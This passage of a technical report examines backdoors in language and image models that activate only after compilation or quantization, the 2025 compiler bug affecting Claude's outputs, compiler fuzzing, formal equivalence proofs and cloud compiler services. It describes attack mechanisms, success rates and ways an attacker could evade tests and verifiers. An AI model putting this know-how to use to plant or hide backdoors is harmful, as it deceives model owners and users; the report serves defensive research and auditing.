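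Fine-tuning didn't remove the natural triggers either. In three models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned, between 88 and 126 of 1,000 inputs still yielded a trigger, as one would expect if the triggers come from rounding and not from anything hidden in the weights. They could still cause trouble when two parties need the same answer from the same model, for example if an investigator reruns a disputed decision on an uncompiled copy.

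### Language models

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in May and since revised) extends the attack to seven openly available language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor activates only when the prompt contains a fixed word and the model is run in an optimised way. As in the image attack, part of the network enlarges the rounding difference, and training makes the later layers respond to it.

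In each of the four tasks, the model chooses between two answers. It decides whether a film review is positive, whether a medical treatment is safe, whether a robot should carry out an action, or which of two software tools to use. Wang and colleagues tested 80 prompts per task under three optimisation settings. The table shows how often prompts containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer, averaged over models and tasks. Some of the averages are calculated from the detailed results, and each maximum is the average for the worst model.

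| Setting | What it does | Before optimisation | After optimisation | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductor, PyTorch's compiler | Rewrites and fuses operations | 11% | 85.1% | 0.6% (maximum 2%) |
| CUDA Graphs | Records a series of GPU operations and replays it | 41% | 61.7% | 5% (maximum 13%) |
| INT8 quantization | Stores weights as 8-bit integers | 4% | 95.4% | 24% (maximum 50%) |

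The CUDA Graphs result is weak. Random guessing between two answers would produce the attacker's answer 50% of the time, and the trigger already produced it 41% of the time before optimisation. Replaying the same GPU operations doesn't change the arithmetic, as Wang and colleagues point out, so any difference must come from other changes made while preparing the model for replay. The INT8 result is strong, but it belongs to an older family of attacks that exploit much larger changes to the weights. The Inductor result is therefore the best evidence for a new danger.

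Wang and colleagues then moved the models built for Inductor to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The average success rate fell to 55.3%, still far above the 11% before optimisation, and was at least 50% in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. But the backdoor largely disappeared from one of the Llama models, so a supplier couldn't count on it surviving a change of serving software.

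The experiments are also narrow. They compare the model's scores for two possible answers instead of testing what it writes freely. In the one example where optimisation supposedly turns a refusal into harmful advice, the refusal is followed by the same opening line of advice as the harmful answer. Wang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary, and they tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

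They tried three defences against the Inductor version:

- *Adding noise to the input* cut the average success rate from 85% to 47%, but on one model it made almost no difference.
- *Raising the numerical precision* left the rate at 77%. It did make the attack easier to expose, because the trigger now usually worked before optimisation too, but a tester would still have to know the trigger.
- *Fine-tuning the later layers on clean examples* cut the rate to 2% or less on every model, without reducing accuracy.

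Clean fine-tuning needs trusted examples and GPU time, and because it changes the weights, the owner has to retest the model. It is also less reliable than the Inductor figures suggest. Under INT8, one model still gave the attacker's answer half the time after fine-tuning. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on three image classifiers, fine-tuning left attack success rates of 5% to 24%, compared with 1% to 10% for clean models. It worked better against the hardware-triggered near-ties, at most 6% of which still worked after a single training step. None of these tests used a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning.

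### Quantization, the older relative

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so many different weights become the same stored value. If the available values are 0.1 apart, for example, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. A supplier can therefore adjust the full-precision weights within these ranges until the model behaves well, while the quantized version stays malicious. Researchers demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers by 2021 and on language models in 2024. The attacks usually need no trigger in the prompt, because quantization itself activates the malicious behaviour.

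The early attacks on language models worked only with simple rounding schemes. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended them to GGUF, a family of formats used by the popular programs llama.cpp and ollama. They tested three models in nine of these formats. Quantization raised the rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points, and the rate at which the model inserted the attacker's chosen content by as much as 85. Volunteers often convert models to GGUF and upload them for others, so a well-meaning volunteer can activate the attack and pass it on.

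Both attacks and defences have improved since then. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) presents a newer attack on three simple quantization formats. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model. The quantized version mentioned McDonald's in 76% of its answers to ordinary requests, while the full-precision version never did. Two older attacks reached about 20%.

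Seo and colleagues' own defence runs each layer's full-precision and quantized forms on the same data and adds a small correction for the largest differences. It needs 50 harmless prompts and no knowledge of the attack. In its most thorough form, it cut average attack success rates to below 4% in most tests, with a worst case of about 11%. It also cut the success rate of a different kind of attack, which several earlier defences had missed, from 68% to 0.3%. The thorough version increased the average model's memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 gibibytes, losing much of the memory that quantization saves. A lighter version needed only 2.9 gibibytes, but the second kind of attack still succeeded 7% of the time. Seo and colleagues haven't tested either version against an attacker who designs the model to keep the differences small on harmless prompts.

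### Testing the version that will run

In all these attacks, the owner tests one version of the model and deploys another. The remedy is to test the compiled model in the configuration in which it will run. This configuration includes the compiler version and settings, the numerical precision, the chip, the batch size (how many inputs the model processes at once) and the serving software.

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, changing the batch size left some backdoors working nearly every time and disabled others almost completely. For some models, dividing an A100 into virtual GPUs changed the answer. A compiler update could also change the order of additions, so the owner should repeat the tests after each update. With just-in-time compilation, the tests should run on a machine set up like the production ones.

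Ordinary test prompts have a good chance of exposing a quantization attack that needs no trigger, if the tester looks for the right kind of misbehaviour. They are unlikely to expose a backdoor with a secret trigger, but the owner could run backdoor detectors on the compiled version. Detectors such as Neural Cleanse need gradients, which some compiled versions don't support. PyTorch's compiler can produce a version that does, and Wang and colleagues used this to train their attack. Neural Cleanse might therefore work on such a version, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report trying it.

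As with ImpNet, an owner can compare the compiled model's outputs on a random sample of live requests with those from a reference run. This works even though the supplier made the original model, because the uncompiled version answers triggered inputs correctly. The reference run must not use the same optimisations, or the trigger would affect both copies. The comparison won't reveal a conventional backdoor, which affects the original and compiled versions alike.

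If speed isn't important, the owner can skip compilation and deploy the version they tested. They should still use the same type of GPU for testing and deployment, since a near-tie can come out differently on another chip.

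## The compiler bug that altered Claude's output in 2025

In late August 2025, a compiler bug began to change the output of some of Anthropic's Claude models, with no attacker involved. Anthropic was better placed to find the cause than most model owners would be, because it had the weights and its own source code and could consult the engineers who had developed the faulty operation. It still needed about ten days to remove the fault from one model and two and a half weeks to remove it from another. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes the bug and two unrelated issues, a routing error that sent some requests to the wrong servers and a misconfiguration that put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some answers.

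The compiler was XLA:TPU, which translates models into instructions for Google's TPU chips. Anthropic also runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

### How Claude picks the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the sampling code draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the code should always pick the most likely token. Anthropic also uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest.

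Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, "the" 0.03 and "a" 0.015. With a threshold of 0.99, the code draws from these three and ignores thousands of others. If "Paris" is missing from the list, the code has to choose a word with a low probability, and the rest of the answer continues from that word.

Finding the most likely tokens means sorting a long list, and Claude's models are so large that the list is spread over many chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate top-k operation, which returns roughly the k largest numbers. *Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method for this. The first stage splits the list into parts and takes the largest number from each, and the second sorts only those numbers. If the two largest numbers in the list fall in the same part, the method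 loses the second one, but it always keeps the largest because that number is also the largest in its part. Anthropic had accepted some errors among the least likely tokens because they shouldn't affect quality.

### The workaround that hid the bug

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. The models calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. The part of the TPU that processes these probabilities natively uses 32-bit numbers, so the XLA compiler can save time by doing some steps in 32 bits, and one of its flags allows this by default. Two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token could therefore be working with different numbers.

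As a simplified example of how a token can disappear, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.401. In this range, bf16 numbers are 1/512 apart, so 0.401 rounds to about 0.4004 in this 16-bit format. If one step finds the maximum at 32 bits, and a second step keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high, the second step discards the most likely token. Using the same precision for both steps, whether 16 or 32 bits, would have kept the token.

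Anthropic added a workaround for temperature zero. In August 2025 its engineers traced the problem to the compiler flag, and on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) they deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. Believing they had fixed the root cause, they removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation returned completely wrong results and sometimes left out the most likely token.

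The code that reproduced the bug gave correct results on a CPU, so even a careful test there would have missed it. According to a note in the source code of JAX (2021), a library often used with XLA, its approximate top-k is optimised only for TPUs and falls back to ordinary sorting on other hardware, which may explain the difference.

Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. After users' complaints pointed to the same fault in Opus 3, it reversed the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change for that model too, as a precaution. While the XLA team worked on the compiler, Anthropic switched to an exact top-k, which turned out to have a much smaller performance penalty than it once had.

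### Why it was hard to find

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. The benchmarks were too noisy to show the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so they often couldn't look at the failures. The three bugs affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

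The same prompt could also work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one and whether debugging tools were on. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in the same compiler. To inspect a value in the middle of a fused kernel, engineers usually make the kernel write it to main memory. This splits the kernel in two, so XLA arranges memory and registers differently, and the bug may vanish.

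In one case described by Cano and colleagues, a program rounded numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the results from the originals to get the rounding errors. XLA kept everything at 32 bits and skipped the rounding, so all 131,072 computed errors were zero. Splitting the kernel sent the numbers through 16-bit memory, which restored the rounding and hid the fault. They now pause the chip and read the registers of the intact kernel instead.

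A more specific test might have caught the top-k bug sooner. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, complaining that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed outputs and left someone to judge them. An automatic check could find the most likely token separately and raise an alarm whenever it was missing from the top-k list. It could run on live requests without anybody reading them. Both calculations would need the same precision, or the December problem would set off false alarms. A malicious compiler could get around this check because it would compile the check too.

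Replaying requests on trusted software is harder to evade. Comparing two answers to the same prompt normally reveals little, because sampling is random. *DiFR* (2025) solves this by replaying a model's answers with the same random numbers, and reports that this detects even subtle misconfigurations. The method has not yet been tested with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation.

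### How many tests a random fault takes

Anthropic didn't publish a failure rate for the compiler bug, so assume that it hit one request in 1,000 at random. If each request fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1/1,000, a thousand test requests have a 63% chance of triggering the bug at least once, and about 4,600 have a 99% chance. Running that many is feasible, but someone must still recognise the bad answer. If a tester spots only one error in ten, because the model recovers from the others, a 99% chance of detection takes about 46,000 requests.

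A benchmark score is a poor way to detect the fault. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's 4,600 questions correctly. Chance alone moves the score by about 0.6 percentage points from one set of questions to another. The fault would lower the score by less than 0.1 points even if it made every affected answer wrong. Detecting a drop that small between two independent sets of questions would require more than a million questions in each set.

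The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble production. The real bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, so tests at other batch sizes would have missed it no matter how many requests they included.

Random testing would rarely detect a backdoor like ImpNet's, because p is practically zero for ordinary requests. User complaints wouldn't help much either. Anthropic's users noticed the compiler bug because it made their answers worse, but the person who sends a backdoor's trigger is usually the attacker, who wants the altered answer.

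The incident is good evidence that a compiler can change a production model's answers for days or weeks, even at a company with the weights, the code and the vendor's help. It is much weaker evidence of how long a backdoor would last, because some of the delay in finding the bug came from its erratic behaviour and from the other two bugs, and an attacker couldn't count on either. Once the defender had a single triggering input, a dependable backdoor would be easier to reproduce than this bug. The case also doesn't show how hard it would be to insert malicious code into XLA, since nobody had tampered with it.

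### What fuzzing finds in honest compilers

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated tests. For a machine-learning compiler, each test is usually a small model. The fuzzer compiles it and reports a bug if the compiler crashes or if the compiled model's outputs differ too much from those of an uncompiled or less optimised version. NNSmith, from 2023, generates random valid models. WhiteFox, from 2024, uses a language model to read the compiler's source and write tests aimed at particular optimisations.

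Newer tools find bugs that these two miss. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes patterns from a compiler's own test suite and inserts them into models generated by NNSmith. In 12-hour runs on TVM and ONNX Runtime, repeated five times, the tool found 42 distinct bugs, compared with five for NNSmith and four for WhiteFox.

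Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, tested how well five fuzzers could rediscover 77 known bugs that gave wrong outputs without any error message. WhiteFox found 12 and NNSmith four, and all five together found only 26. The fuzzers could not find some of the others because they ran each compiled model only once. In one known bug, a model that should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on successive calls returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler had reused an outdated graph. Li and colleagues then used a language model to rewrite existing tests to resemble past bugs, which revealed 23 new bugs.

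Crashes are much easier to find. In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 123 known bugs in TorchDynamo. Of these, 88 were crashes and 28 gave inconsistent results. The team's own tests found another 23 bugs, and developers confirmed 15 of them.

A long fuzzing run can also miss a rare bug by chance. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a TVM crash that appeared in only two of 10,000 generated programs. If that is its true rate, another 10,000 programs would have about a 13.5% chance of missing it. The paper's fuzzer avoids patterns that trigger bugs it has already found, because one bug often accounts for most of the reports. In one bug it found, PyTorch's compiler replaced the sum of a list of probabilities with exactly 1. The probabilities should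 add up to 1, but rounding in the uncompiled model could leave the sum slightly lower. A later step rounded down to a whole number, so the compiled model could return 1 when the uncompiled model returned 0.

| Study | Compilers | New bugs | Wrong or inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | TVM, ONNX Runtime | 56, of which developers confirmed 42 | 6 of the 42 |
| Li and colleagues | PyTorch | 23 | All 23 |
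| Feng and colleagues | TVM, PyTorch, ONNX Runtime | 25 | 10 |
| Cano and colleagues | XLA:TPU | More than 142 fixed, 103 under review | The vast majority |

The last row comes from Google's own work on XLA, the compiler in the Claude incident. XLA already had nearly 200,000 test cases. Cano and colleagues added output comparisons to the system that tests different settings for speed, and had AI agents read the compiler's code, write tests and draft repairs. They steered the agents away from crashes, which partly explains the high share of silent errors. One of the bugs made a top-k calculation return the wrong positions for the largest numbers.

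Finding a fault doesn't guarantee a quick repair. The daily tests flagged one bug a few days before it made a customer's evaluation metrics fall a hundredfold, but the team didn't deploy a fix in time. False alarms make this problem worse because, according to Cano and colleagues, engineers start to ignore a testing tool if even 5% of its reports are wrong.

Compilers that nobody has tampered with contain so many silent errors that a mismatch between the original and compiled models is weak evidence of an attack. An attacker could also disguise a planted fault as an ordinary bug. Fuzzing is also unlikely to activate a hidden trigger, because it usually tests each model on only a few ordinary inputs.

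Auditors who read the compiler's code don't have to guess the trigger, and AI has made reading it much faster. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes spending more than $10,000 in a few hours on AI agents that read LLVM's source code. The agents reported hundreds of plausible bugs. One could corrupt data when several threads share memory, and fuzzing would probably have missed it. But the agents were looking for mistakes, not for code that someone had tried to hide, and some of their reports were wrong.

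Lebar couldn't do the same with ptxas, NVIDIA's low-level GPU compiler, because NVIDIA distributes it only as a binary. An AI-written fuzzer still found about 80 programs that ptxas compiled incorrectly, although some probably shared a cause. Lebar could only report them to NVIDIA and wait, whereas AMD's compiler is open source, so the first five fixes to it were available immediately. Lebar suspects that, with a large enough budget, AI models could find bugs in ptxas by reading its machine code.

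## Proving that a compiled model computes the same function

Unlike a test, a proof that the compiled model computes the same function as the original covers every possible input, including a backdoor's trigger.

A compiler optimises a model by applying rewrite rules, each of which replaces a piece of the graph with a faster equivalent. Researchers take two approaches to proving that the compiled model computes the same function as the original. One is to prove every rule correct once, which covers all the models the compiler will ever process. The other, translation validation, is to check the result of each compilation by proving that the output is equivalent to the input. The owner has to repeat this proof for every model, but doesn't have to trust the compiler or see its source. Translation validation therefore suits an owner who has only the vendor's compiler binary, as long as they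 can read the code it produces.

### A scale and a shift

Suppose one step of a model multiplies its input x by a and adds b, and the next step multiplies the result by c and adds d. A compiler can fold the two steps into one:

c(ax + b) + d = (ca)x + (cb + d)

A compiler may replace c(ax + b) + d with (ca)x + (cb + d). It calculates ca and cb + d in advance, which leaves one multiplication and one addition at run time instead of two of each. The prover must show that the two expressions are equal for all real values of a, b, c, d and x, often using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. The solver checks whether any values make the two expressions differ. If it proves that none do, the rule is correct for every input. If the compiler had wrongly used b + d as the constant, the solver could return a counterexample, such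 as b = 1, c = 2 and zero for everything else.

In a real model, x is a tensor, and a, b, c and d may have a separate value for each channel. The prover then must also show that both sides have the same shape and that each element uses the right channel's values.

In floating-point arithmetic, the equation c(ax + b) + d = (ca)x + (cb + d) does not always hold. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits, with a = c = 1.05, b = 0.4, d = 0.2 and x = 3. The original steps give 3.15, 3.55, 3.73 (rounded from 3.7275) and 3.93. In the folded version, ca rounds from 1.1025 to 1.10, so the result is 3.30 + 0.62 = 3.92. A prover that followed the rounding rules exactly would reject this harmless optimisation.

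A verification tool could instead try to prove that the two results never differ by more than some ε for any input x in a stated range. This is harder because ε tends to grow from layer to layer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifying the output of commercial language-model services, takes this approach because exact identities don't account for rounding. For each operation, it lists the permitted ways to do the calculation and a limit on the error any of them can cause. Most other tools prove equality over the real numbers and leave rounding to tests.

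### Proving the rules once

In *TensorRight*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) set out to verify the 175 rewrite rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier. XLA's developers had relied on unit tests and restricted some rules to cases they could reason about. For example, they excluded one kind of padding from a rule, writing in a source-code comment that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a more general rule that includes this padding.

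The rules are supposed to work for tensors with any number of axes, but a rule that holds for one axis can fail for two. In an example from Arora and colleagues, one side of a rule keeps the first half of the positions along each axis, and the other side keeps every second position. Both sides then set an element to zero if its position, counting from 0, is 1 or higher on every axis. In a one-dimensional list, this leaves only the element at position 0 unchanged, so the two sides agree. In a two-dimensional table, it leaves the whole first row and first column unchanged, and the two sides differ.

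The number of axes has no upper limit, so for each rule TensorRight calculates a number of axes above which no new kind of counterexample can appear. An SMT solver then checks the cases up to that number. For 110 rules, checking one case was enough.

TensorRight could express 121 of the 175 rules and proved 115 of those. It could not express any of the 29 rules that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, such as those that reshape it. Some proofs about sums needed hints from the user.

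These proofs help honest developers avoid mistakes, but they offer little protection against a compiler attacker, who can leave all 115 rules intact and add an extra optimisation pass. Arora and colleagues also proved the rules as written in TensorRight's own language, not the C++ code that XLA runs. A fully verified compiler would close both gaps. CompCert is one for C, and researchers have built another for ATL, a small tensor language. Nothing comparable exists for XLA or TensorRT.

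### Checking each compilation

Researchers had built an SMT-based translation validator for MLIR by 2022. Newer tools can check whole large language models, and two of them focus on how software splits a model across many chips. The software cuts up the model's matrices and adds steps in which the chips exchange results, so the graph changes a lot and mistakes are common.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's single-device graph with the plan for training it on up to 8,192 GPUs. A formula covering hundreds of billions of weights would be too large for any solver, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into matching stages and shrinks the tensors in each stage. Shrinking works because a matrix multiplication applies the same formula to every entry of its result. Lu and colleagues prove that if two matching stages are equal for the small tensors, they are also equal for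 the full-sized ones. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, then checks each stage. In a test, TrainVerify caught all 14 faulty plans recreated from real bugs.

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, a tool that checks whether two models are equivalent. Scalify relies mainly on an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It first records how the two models' inputs and weights correspond, then applies rewrite rules and merges groups. The models are equivalent if their outputs end up in the same group. Scalify reuses its results for layers with the same structure. It caught 17 of 19 recreated bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software for its AI chips.

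Scalify checked Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor. Zulkifli and colleagues say TrainVerify takes days on this model, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours for a Llama 3 model of the same size. The tasks also differed. Scalify compared graphs for running the model on 32 processor cores, while TrainVerify covered a full training step run on thousands of GPUs, including the gradients.

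*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia et al., 2026) compares two separately written versions of a model, one from Hugging Face's Transformers library and one from vLLM. The paper's tool, Emerge, runs both versions on sample inputs and looks for intermediate values that match to within a tolerance of 0.01. It then proposes a rewrite rule that would explain each match and tries to prove the rule. Across five models, Emerge used 86 rules, counting repeats. It proved 64 of them and tested the other 22 on random inputs, because those involved operations it could not analyse, such as fused attention kernels.

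An attacker could hide a trigger detector inside a fused kernel, and testing with random inputs would almost certainly miss it. Emerge also can't detect a branch that its sample inputs never activate, which is why it missed two of 13 known bugs. It is useful for finding ordinary mistakes, but it is not much better than testing at finding a hidden trigger.

### Down to the GPU code

All the graph tools assume that each operation's kernel is correct. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) checks that assumption by proving that a GPU kernel computes the same function as a reference version in PyTorch. AI agents write the proofs, and the proof assistant Lean 4 checks every step. The kernel can be in CUDA, in AMD's HIP, or in PTX, the low-level language that NVIDIA's tools produce from CUDA.

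A fixed translator first turns the kernel's text into a mathematical description of what each instruction does. LARK then has to prove that no thread can write to memory that another thread is using at the same time, so that the rest of the proof can treat the threads as if they ran one after another. Next, an agent groups the instructions into loops and larger segments, and Lean checks that the grouping changes nothing. Finally, agents prove that the segments together compute the PyTorch function.

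In one example, a matrix-multiplication kernel of about 300 lines is missing one barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for one another, so one thread can overwrite data that another is still reading. The kernel might pass every test, because the threads may always happen to run in a safe order on a particular GPU. LARK rejects the kernel and shows where the barrier belongs.

LARK also rejected all 42 kernels in which Zhang and colleagues had planted a single fault. When they tried it on ten kernels from popular open-source projects, it verified nine and found a harmless conflict between threads in the tenth. However, they had adapted the kernels first, and in nine of the ten the changes affected what the code does, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

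The table shows how long each tool took and what it leaves unchecked. None of the five proves a limit on rounding errors.

| Tool | What it compares | Reported cost | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRight, by Arora and colleagues | The two sides of an XLA rewrite rule | Under 1 second for 108 rules, at most 23 seconds | XLA's own code and all later stages |
| TrainVerify, by Lu and colleagues | Single-device and distributed training graphs | 0.2 to 9 hours per model | Kernels and communication libraries |
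| Scalify, by Zulkifli and colleagues | Single-device and distributed inference graphs | 48 seconds to 3 minutes per model | Everything below the graph |
| Emerge, by Zhan and colleagues | Transformers and vLLM graphs | 11 to 350 seconds per model | The inside of fused kernels, which it only tests |
| LARK, by Zhang and colleagues | A GPU kernel and its PyTorch reference | 62 to 529 million input tokens per verified production kernel | The final translation to machine code, and the chip |

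LARK's cost is manageable for a library kernel that thousands of people use, because one proof covers them all until the code changes. The cost is a bigger problem for a compiler that generates new kernels for every model. A proof about PTX code also doesn't cover NVIDIA's ptxas, which turns PTX into machine code, and Lebar found miscompilations in ptxas.

### What a proof would stop

ImpNet's hidden branch can't pass a sound equivalence check that covers it. The altered model returns (1 − q) · f(x) + q · m, which differs from the original model's output f(x) whenever the trigger sets q to 1 and m is not equal to f(x). The prover doesn't have to find such an input, because it can't complete a proof of equivalence if one exists. This would be true even if the attacker used the digital-signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues designed, whose trigger no efficient algorithm can find.

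But a failed proof is only weak evidence of an attack. Zulkifli and colleagues acknowledge that Scalify can fail to verify a correct graph. In LARK's tests, every AI model failed to complete the proofs for two benchmark kernels, on both PTX and CUDA, because the proofs were too difficult. If an owner gets used to accepting unproved compilations, an attacker only has to make the altered code hard to verify.

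The compiler attacker can also give the checker a clean graph and put the branch in the machine code. Lu and colleagues assume that, once the plan is fixed, the software underneath carries it out. This assumption is reasonable for finding accidental errors but not when the software may be malicious. TrainVerify and Scalify also get both graphs they compare from the framework under test. If an attacker altered that framework to add the same branch to both graphs, the outputs would match.

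To catch a malicious compiler, the owner should get the reference graph from an independent tool and start the check from the file that will run. LARK comes closer to this because its translator reads the kernel's own text, converts the result back into text, and stops unless the two texts match byte for byte.

A proof that the original and compiled models are equal over the real numbers does not stop the model supplier from planting a backdoor. In the attacks by Chen and colleagues, the two versions are the same function in exact arithmetic, so the proof would be correct and the backdoor would still work. A bound on the rounding error would help only if it were tight. If each layer can make a difference ten times larger, an error of 0.0000001 after the first layer can grow to 0.1 after the seventh. An honest model might have a bound just as large, so the bound wouldn't distinguish a malicious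 model from an honest one. Requiring the compiled model to match the original bit for bit would remove the rounding difference that the attack needs, but it would also rule out many of the optimisations that make compilation worthwhile. Quantisation changes the weights, so exact equivalence generally fails for honest and malicious models alike.

An intruder can replace the compiled file after the check, or tamper with the runtime or driver. The owner can record a cryptographic hash of the verified file and compare it before loading, but an intruder who controls the production machine can fake that comparison.

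Proving equivalence also does little to rule out theft or a takeover of the host. A compiled model that returns the right scores while copying its weights to an outsider still computes the same function. LARK's description of the GPU assumes unlimited memory, so a kernel could write outside the area assigned to it and still pass. Clifford and colleagues cite a warning from D'Silva and colleagues that even a correct, formally sound optimisation can break security guarantees in the source code.

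### Checking the checker

The checker is a program too, and an attacker who controls it can make it approve anything. Clifford and colleagues raise this problem about a formally verified C compiler. They say its machine-assisted proofs create a potential bootstrap problem, because "the tools used for validation can only be validated by themselves." An attacker could exploit this as Thompson described, by altering the compiler that builds the checker so that the checker accepts one particular backdoor.

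Owners have to trust something, but they can reduce how much they have to trust. Finding a proof is difficult and may take a large, complicated program. Checking a finished proof is much simpler, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from fixed rules. A small program can do this, and people can read it or write a second version independently. In LARK, even if the agents that write the proofs were careless or malicious, Lean would still reject an invalid proof.

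LARK also exports each finished proof as a separate Lean project that anyone can check without running LARK. The owner can check the proof on a machine that the compiler's vendor has never touched, or ask an outside auditor to check it. If the kernel takes the weights as input, the proof covers all possible weights, so the owner doesn't have to show them to the auditor.

TensorRight and TrainVerify depend on an SMT solver, which is a much larger program to trust. An owner could run the same queries on a second solver, such as cvc5, which Arora and colleagues used for one of their rules. This helps only if the two solvers are independent, since two programs built on the same compromised server could both be altered. Diverse double-compiling can help confirm that a checker's binary matches its source.

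A correct checker can also certify the wrong claim. LARK relies on a Lean description of what each GPU instruction does and a Lean version of the PyTorch function. Zhang and colleagues tested the instruction descriptions against real GPUs using random numbers. An AI agent writes the Lean version of the function, which is tested against the original but not proved equivalent to it. If an attacker slipped a hidden branch into that version, a kernel with the same branch would pass the check. Someone therefore has to read both the instruction descriptions and the Lean function, but they are fixed before any kernel arrives, so one careful review can serve for many kernels.

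## Sending a model to a vendor's cloud compiler: Qualcomm AI Hub and SageMaker Neo

A customer of a cloud compiler has even less to inspect than someone who installs a closed compiler, because the cloud compiler runs on the provider's machines. Qualcomm, which makes the Snapdragon chips in many phones, offers one such service, AI Hub Workbench, for free. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs another, SageMaker Neo.

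### A job on AI Hub Workbench

Qualcomm's *Getting started* gives the code for a whole job. The example compiles MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, for a Samsung Galaxy S24:

1. The customer exports the model on their own computer, using random numbers as the example input.
2. Qualcomm's client program uploads the exported model, with its trained weights, and the customer names the phone, the input shape and the output format. Qualcomm's servers compile it.
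3. Qualcomm runs the compiled model on a real phone, using a picture that the customer supplies.
4. The customer downloads the phone's raw scores and converts them into probabilities.
5. The customer downloads the compiled model and builds it into an app.

Profiling, which measures speed and memory use, now happens in the third step. According to Qualcomm's *Running Inference & Profiling*, the phone runs the model 100 times to get a stable timing and once more to time each layer.

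The provider receives the graph, the weights, the input shape, the name of the target device and any test pictures. The class names stay on the customer's computer, because the example code matches scores to names there.

Besides the compiled model and the scores, the customer gets a performance report. One of Qualcomm's *Profile Job Results* (2026) covers an image model that ran on a Galaxy S26 in an estimated 9.29 milliseconds, entirely on the neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip designed for such work. The report also lists the version of each piece of software, which helps a customer repeat the compilation elsewhere but doesn't prove that those versions produced the compiled model.

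### What Qualcomm promises

Qualcomm promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that each phone runs only one customer's model at a time and that other users can't see a customer's models or data. When a job ends, Qualcomm wipes the customer's files from temporary storage on the phone and the cloud machines.

That promise doesn't cover the customer's account, where models remain available for later jobs. According to Qualcomm's *Release Notes*, Workbench has also saved a model's intermediate forms since August 2024 and has listed compiled models next to the uploaded ones since February 2026. Qualcomm recommends storing the customer's access token permanently on their workstation, and anyone who steals it may be able to download all of these models.

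The legal position is less clear. Qualcomm's *Terms of Use* (2026), last revised on 3 November, give it a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use, modify and distribute whatever people upload to its platform. They also forbid users to decompile the platform and cap Qualcomm's liability at $100, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But these are general terms for Qualcomm's websites, and Workbench isn't in their list of services. According to the Workbench FAQ, customers who own their model may distribute the compiled version. A company with a valuable model should ask for written terms before uploading it.

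### SageMaker Neo, an ageing alternative

Neo reads the model from an Amazon storage bucket, where the customer must first put it. As AWS's *CreateCompilationJob* explains, the customer grants the service a role that lets it read the model and write the result back. The customer can encrypt the result with their own key and run the job inside a private network. Restricting the role to a single folder also helps, because anyone who can write to the output bucket can replace the compiled model later.

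AWS makes stronger promises than Qualcomm about what it does with models. The *Amazon SageMaker AI FAQs* say that the service doesn't use or share customers' models, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and doesn't access customers' content without consent. Encryption protects the weights from eavesdroppers and anyone who steals a disk, but not from the compiler, which has to read them.

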